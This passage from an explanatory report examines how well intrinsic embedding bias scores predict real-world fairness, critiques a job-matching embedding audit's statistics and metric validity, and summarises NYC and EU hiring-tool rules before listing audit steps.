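| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.287 → 0.261 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.097 → 0.082 |

The gap between answer probabilities fell by 85% to 93%, while the equalized odds difference fell by 1% to 15% in eight cases and rose by half in the ninth. When Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the models instead, eight of the nine equalized odds differences again fell, but the one for Llama on the credit data rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

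A sign test on the nine fine-tuned results gives *p* = 0.019, but it uses only the direction of each change and assumes the results are independent, although they share models and datasets. The researchers say they have not shown a direct or monotonic relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness. Their intrinsic score compares answer probabilities, so it is neither an association test on vectors nor a classifier AUC.

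These results seem more positive than those of Tokpo and colleagues, but the two studies may be consistent. Most of the improvements with frozen embeddings were smaller than 0.03, and Tokpo and colleagues could not have reliably detected a change of that size in their TPR gaps. Both studies also found that debiasing the model worked better when combined with gender-swapped training data for the task. On the employment data, with Llama's frozen embeddings, debiasing alone lowered the equalized odds difference to 0.258, gender-swapped data alone lowered it to 0.262, and the two together lowered it to 0.167.

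Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied models that developers adapt with written instructions instead of further training. They gave four models WinoBias sentences and measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun than a female one. They did this for both each model's plain text continuations and its answers to prompts. Within each model, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more across 40 occupations.

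Most of the older studies found weak links between intrinsic and extrinsic scores, but they fine-tuned their models and used different measures for the two kinds of bias. Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, and here both scores come from the same measure on the same sentences, so a high correlation is less surprising. It fits Katô and Miyao's finding that matched measures agree on coreference.

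The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. A simple prompt reduced average bias in the largest Llama model from 22% to 10%, although the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the correlation shows causation.

Their tests of debiasing prompts are closer to an experiment. When they told the smaller Llama model that most people in an occupation had the anti-stereotypical gender, average bias fell from 28% to 9% and the correlation became −0.47, although the model's weights had not changed. But no prompting method worked consistently across all the models.

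### Information that a system doesn't use

A gender classifier can show that vectors encode gender, but it can't show whether a system uses that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on versions of a language task in which a linguistic property, such as tense, could not help them. Classifiers could still recover the property from the models' vectors.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether a model uses a property encoded in its vectors. They removed the property from BERT's vectors with iterative nullspace projection and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

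A classifier could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Classifiers could identify parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, compared with 90% for the random control. Across six linguistic properties, the rank correlation between classifier accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a model can encode information it doesn't use at that stage.

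The same test can show that a model does use gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) removed a single gender direction from one layer of a model that answers questions about images, and the share of "female" answers for nurses dropped to 30%. Adding a female direction produced more female answers, and a random change of equal size had neither effect. The remaining 30% suggests that other directions or layers also carried gender information.

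Removing a gender direction can also make outcomes more unequal. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that doing so in language models that recommend books and films made the recommendations differ more between the groups compared. A removal test therefore needs to measure the outcome for each gender, because a change in the output could be for the worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a complementary test, activation patching, which copies the relevant part of one input's vector into another's and checks whether the output changes to match.

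### Information that stays available

Even if the current system ignores gender information in an embedding, a later system can use it. Orgad and colleagues showed this when they retrained the last layer of the subsampled model on unbalanced data. A removal test before retraining might have found little use of gender, but that result would not have applied to the retrained model.

Only the embedding itself can offer a guarantee that covers every later system. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, if vectors are statistically independent of gender, so is any decision based on them alone:

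$$\Pr(\text{woman}\mid\text{selected})=\Pr(\text{woman})$$

Independence from gender is a much stronger condition than a low AUC from one classifier, and it can make occupation classifiers less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, 85% of them men, and 1,000 nurses, 91% of them women, a perfect occupation classifier would label 90% of the men and 14% of the women as surgeons. If the vectors were independent of gender, a classifier using them would have to label the same share of men and women as surgeons. Its accuracy could be at most 64%, which it would reach by labelling 14% of each group as surgeons and mislabelling most of the male surgeons.

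*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a general proof that, if the test data resembles the training data, such methods cannot both remove group information and keep all the information useful for the task. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that full removal conflicts with most fairness criteria when group and outcome are related. It recommends reducing the encoded group information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

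### Sharing one embedding

When several teams build on the same embedding, as with Meta's user vectors, each team has to test its own system. A high gender AUC is not enough reason to reject the embedding, because a system built on it may not use the gender information. But that information stays available, so one team's good result may not hold for another team's system, or for its own after retraining.

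The provider of a shared embedding usually can't foresee every use, so it has a reason to remove gender information that no expected task needs. But partial removal can make a system more biased, as Prost and colleagues found, so the provider should first try the new vectors in a few typical systems. Teams that train their own last layer can balance their training data instead. The experiment with unchanged RoBERTa suggests that this can greatly reduce the gaps without changing the embedding, though a team would have to maintain the balance each time it retrains.

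A search system that ranks directly by cosine similarity has no trained layer to correct or ignore what the vectors contain. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which an embedding model finds documents and a language model answers from them. The researchers created embedding models with different levels of bias and connected each to six language models. The bias of the whole system rose linearly with the bias of the embedding model, but the slope depended on the language model. Systems that use the same embedding and retrieve the same documents can therefore show different amounts of bias.

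## Auditing a job-matching embedding

Yadav, who works at the staffing company Randstad, audited six multilingual embedding models of the kind used to match candidates to jobs, none of which Randstad uses. The audit shows how a bias result that looks overwhelming can weaken when checked. One check revealed a statistical error in an early version of the analysis. Another cast doubt on the main result, but that result remains in the paper.

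### What the score measures

The audit used 99,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. For each of the 28 professions, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's. The overall score is the unweighted average of the 28 means, so large professions don't dominate it. Yadav interprets a higher score as less bias, because it means that men's and women's biographies in the same profession have more similar vectors.

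Unlike WEAT, this score doesn't subtract one similarity from another, so it can't show that a posting for surgeons is closer to men's biographies than to women's. It also differs from a classifier's AUC. Consider two embeddings of the same profession:

- In the first, half of the men's biographies and half of the women's are at (1, 0), and the rest are at (0, 1). The vectors contain no information about gender, so the AUC is 0.5. The mean similarity is also 0.5.
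- In the second, every man's biography is at (1, 0) and every woman's is at (0.8, 0.6). The AUC is 1, and the mean similarity is 0.8.

By Yadav's interpretation the second embedding is less biased, although it reveals everyone's gender and the first reveals nobody's.

The reason is visible in the formula. If *m̄* and *f̄* are the mean vectors of the men's and women's biographies, and every biography has length 1, the score is

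$$\bar m\cdot\bar f=\frac{\|\bar m\|^2+\|\bar f\|^2}{2}-\frac{\|\bar m-\bar f\|^2}{2}$$

The first term is the average similarity between people of the same gender. The second is half the squared distance between the two means, the only part that depends on a difference between men and women. Subtracting the score from the average same-gender similarity isolates that part, which is 0 in the first embedding and 0.2 in the second. Yadav doesn't report the same-gender average. An auditor who calculates it should leave out each biography's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would distort the average in small professions.

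### Pairs are not people

An early version of the analysis pooled the similarities of up to about 290 million man–woman pairs and compared two models with a standard significance test. The *p*-value was close to zero for a difference of only 0.0046. Yadav recognized that the test was invalid because each biography appears in thousands of pairs. An unusual biography shifts all of its pairs together, so the pairs aren't independent evidence.

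The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose each pair's similarity is an overall mean, plus an amount specific to the man, an amount specific to the woman and a remainder specific to the pair. With *n_M* men and *n_F* women, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n_F}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_M\,n_F}}$$

With 500 men and 500 women, and standard deviations of 0.03 for the two personal amounts and 0.04 for the remainder, the correct standard error is 0.0019. Treating the 250,000 pairs as independent gives 0.00012, which is 16 times too small. If two separate samples of this size differed by 0.0046, the difference would be 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant at the 5% level, but treating the pairs as independent would put it at 28.

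Yadav's repair compares two models using one score per profession from each, which gives 28 paired differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones hold more of the high ranks. To estimate the uncertainty within a profession, the audit draws men and women at random with replacement, recalculates the two mean vectors and takes their dot product. The dot product equals the mean cosine over all pairs, so the audit doesn't have to recompute millions of cosines.

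Even with the corrected test, a very low *p*-value shows only that the two models differ, not that the difference has anything to do with gender. All 28 scores come from the same embedding, so one change to its overall geometry can shift every profession's score in the same direction.

### A large difference that depended on geometry

The audit compared two ways of fine-tuning a model. Binary classification trains it to distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents. Knowledge distillation trains it to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, here the original E5 model of the same size.

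Yadav's second benchmark was StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions. The score is how much more similar the context is, on average, to the stereotyped completions than to the anti-stereotyped ones. Scores in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Mean similarity | Difference from E5-Base (95% interval) | *p* | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender |
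|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | – | 0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| E5-Base, binary | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.002) | 0.22 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | −0.177 (−0.187 to −0.167) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | **0.0129** | **0.0132** |
| E5-Large, binary | 0.719 | −0.057 (−0.080 to −0.035) | 0.00006 | −0.0015 | 0.0064 |
| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | −0.191 (−0.202 to −0.181) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | **0.0066** | 0.0025 |
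| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | – | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |

The audit had no scores for the original E5-Large, so the two E5-Large rows combine the effects of model size and fine-tuning. The three versions of E5-Base give the cleanest comparison. Distillation lowered the mean similarity from 0.776 to 0.599, and the *p*-value is the lowest that 28 pairs allow, which means the score fell in every profession.

Yadav then repeated the analysis after subtracting the mean vector from every embedding, and again after removing the top principal components. The difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes changed sign. Yadav doesn't give the size of these changes but accepts that the drop in similarity alone is not conclusive.

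A change in anisotropy could produce the whole drop. Suppose that a component common to all biographies makes up 72% of each vector's squared length, and that the remaining parts have an average cosine of 0.2. The mean similarity is then 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.2, or 0.776. If the common component shrinks to 50%, the mean similarity falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.60. This fall almost exactly matches the drop in the audit, even though the remaining parts of men's and women's vectors are as similar to each other as before.

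Distillation could easily cause such a shift. Yadav gives MarginMSE as an example of the training objective, which trains a model to match the teacher's gap between the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant document. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves those gaps unchanged, so the objective doesn't hold the average similarity fixed.

Even after centring, the score isn't a good measure of gender bias, because it rises when a model separates professions more clearly, whether or not the model treats men and women differently. Removing top components might also remove some of the gender information. The reversals therefore show only that we can't use this score to determine whether distillation reduced bias.

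The StereoSet results are better evidence, because a constant added to every cosine cancels out when one similarity is subtracted from another. Stretching the space could still enlarge the StereoSet scores. In the example above, differences between the remaining parts would grow by a factor of 1.8. That would raise E5-Base's profession score from 0.0018 to about 0.003, still far below the distilled model's 0.0129.

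StereoSet's profession category covers stereotypes about occupations in general, which need not involve gender. In the gender category, the binary model scored slightly higher than the distilled one (0.0142 against 0.0132), although only the distilled model's score was significant. The audit also ran 24 StereoSet tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction, which requires a *p*-value below 0.002, the profession result would remain significant for the distilled E5-Base (0.0004) but not for the distilled E5-Large (0.016).

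Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias and that companies can manage bias by choosing how they fine-tune. The results support only part of this. The distilled models place biographies further apart, and the distilled E5-Base seems to favour stereotyped statements about occupations, but there is little evidence that distillation made men's and women's biographies more distinct. Yadav suggests that distillation preserves and compresses subtle demographic information from the teacher, but the audit doesn't test this, and it is unclear why copying a model would make the copy more biased than the original. A company choosing a training method would also want several models trained each way, because with only one of each, a difference in bias could come from random variation between training runs.

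### Eight tests for a bias score

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, offer a more systematic way to find such problems. Bias measures can't be checked against a ground truth, so they borrow eight tests that social scientists use for concepts they can't observe directly. The first six tests concern validity and the last two reliability. This table applies them to the mean-similarity score.

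| Test | What it asks | Mean similarity within professions |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure pass basic sanity checks? | No. LaBSE would be by far the most biased model, a reading that Yadav warns against. |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the concept? | No. It doesn't isolate the difference between the genders. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other credible measures of the same concept? | Partly. StereoSet gives some support for professions. |
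| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Untested. The audit includes no rankings of candidates. |
| Hypothesis validity | Can it help to answer research questions? | Doubtful. The answer about distillation changes after centring. |
| Consequential validity | Does using it have good effects? | Unknown. It could lead a company to reject a harmless training method. |
| Inter-annotator agreement | Do different annotators produce the same result? | Not applicable. The gender labels come from pronouns. |
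| Sensitivity | Is the result stable when the settings change? | No. Centring can reverse it. |

Mean similarity's most basic failure is its lack of content validity. Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the divergence between observed associations and reference associations, which the researcher has to state. The reference might be equal association with every group, the make-up of the workforce or the model's own training data. Mean similarity has no such reference. A score of 0.776 would indicate no bias if biographies of the same gender also averaged 0.776, but would indicate bias if they averaged 0.85.

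Bommasani and Liang found a similar fault in an earlier measure, which added a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other. That measure was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the employment figures it should have predicted. They also tested eight debiasing results. Every method reduced bias on the measure it targeted, but in seven cases bias increased on Bommasani and Liang's own measure. An audit should therefore include at least one measure that the developers didn't use when they debiased the model.

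Their test of predictive validity is less useful for a company. Much like the test by Caliskan and colleagues, it checks whether bias in word vectors correlates with the gender balance of 104 professions in US data, but not whether the scores predict how a matching system treats applicants.

### Separating the dataset from the metric

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, point out that researchers usually publish a bias benchmark as a dataset with a formula to apply to it, and that changing either one alone can change the result. They trained an occupation classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in each profession, one balanced by repeating some biographies and the other by dropping some.

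The correlation between the TPR gaps and the share of women in each profession fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75 in both balanced versions. The sum of the precision gaps fell from 0.22 to 0.03 in one balanced version and 0.02 in the other. A measure of sufficiency, which compares true occupations among people with the same prediction, fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when biographies were repeated but rose to 9.15 when some were dropped, even though the classifier was the same throughout.

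The dataset matters for intrinsic scores too. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, compression measured on the biographies had a squared correlation of 0.57 with the sufficiency gap after retraining. When Orgad and Belinkov measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead, the squared correlation was 0.025.

One recommendation for comparing bias benchmarks is to keep either the dataset or the metric fixed while varying the other. Yadav changed both, since StereoSet and the biography test use different texts and different formulas. Agreement between such different benchmarks is reassuring, but disagreement is hard to explain because either the texts or the formulas could be responsible. For example, in an early analysis without statistical correction, a LaBSE model fine-tuned on a classification of occupations came out best on StereoSet and worst on the biographies.

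Yadav also rejected WEAT because its short word lists are unlike résumés. This justifies rejecting the lists but not the formula, which also works on postings and biographies. Computing both *d_W* and a gender classifier's AUC on the same biographies would allow the metrics to be compared without changing the texts about people.

### What the law requires

Yadav presents the audit partly as a response to regulation in New York City and the European Union. Neither asks for an embedding score.

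The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, specifies the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

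For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group above the median score instead of the selection rate, and must calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. WEAT effect sizes, classifier AUCs and mean similarities don't include these rates, so they can't meet the requirement. But if an employer scores applicants by how similar their résumés are to a posting, the auditor can calculate the ratio of these rates from those similarities.

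An impact ratio computed at the median can miss a larger disparity near the top of the list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but men average 0.2 standard deviations higher. The impact ratio for women is 0.85 with a cutoff at the median, but 0.66 with a cutoff at the top 5%, who might make up the shortlist. Unlike the TPR gap, the ratio also doesn't account for qualifications.

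The rules also don't require a margin of error. Another of the city's examples has 92 men and 76 women, with a ratio of 0.82. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance to employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out inferring applicants' demographic data with software, so a gender classifier can't supply missing labels, however high its AUC. The guidance also says that the city's law on these tools doesn't apply when a tool scans a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific position, which is a common use of embeddings. The department's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) covers a tool that does assess applicants only if its output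 is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule other conclusions.

This law doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool after a poor result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The state comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

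The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. It classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but Article 10 doesn't specify a metric. The technical documentation listed on the Commission's *Annex IV* page includes the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, the system's accuracy for specific groups and an explanation of why its performance metrics are appropriate.

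That file could include an embedding score, for example as evidence about bias in the training data. The score couldn't replace accuracy figures for each group, and the developer would have to explain how it is relevant to the finished system. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for recruitment systems apply from December 2, 2027.

### The steps of an audit

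The order of the steps matters because each one limits what an auditor can learn from the later ones. An auditor who starts with a convenient benchmark may later find that it is unrelated to the decision being audited.

1. **State the claim.** Name the system, the decision and the people it affects, and say what an unbiased result would be. "The embedding is fair" is too vague to test. "Qualified women and men are equally likely to reach the shortlist of 50" is specific enough. Report the claim and the largest gap that would be acceptable, both fixed before seeing any results.

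2. **Choose the items and labels.** Use real postings and résumés in the format that the system processes. Report how many people of each gender there are in each occupation, where the gender labels come from, and how many people have no label or one that the analysis leaves out.

3. **Measure association.** Use postings as targets and men's and women's résumés as attributes. Report *d_W* with the type of standard deviation, the mean cosine for each combination of sets, and the range of results over several reasonable choices of postings. Get the interval by resampling people, keeping all of a person's documents together.

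4. **Measure extractability.** Train a gender classifier and test it on different people. Report the AUC overall and within occupations, each with an interval, alongside the AUC with shuffled labels. If the résumés contain names and pronouns, repeat the test without them.

5. **Check the geometry.** Report the average cosine between unrelated documents and the same-gender baseline for any cross-gender similarity. Then repeat the association test after centring, whitening and removing top components. If the sign changes, report that the direction of the association is uncertain. Keep the original scores in the report too.

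6. **Test the whole system.** Run the complete ranking, including any later model that reorders the results. Report the TPR gap at the real length of the shortlist, the selection rates and impact ratios, and how far a candidate moves when only the gender cues in the résumé change. The sample has to be large enough for the claim. If about half of qualified people reach the shortlist, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point TPR gap at the 5% level requires about 1,600 qualified people of each gender.

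7. **Decide on the basis of the system's results.** Past evidence that embedding scores predict unfair behaviour is too mixed for a good score to excuse a large gap in the shortlist. If the embedding scores are high but the gap is small, report both, and repeat step 6 whenever someone retrains or replaces a component that uses the vectors.
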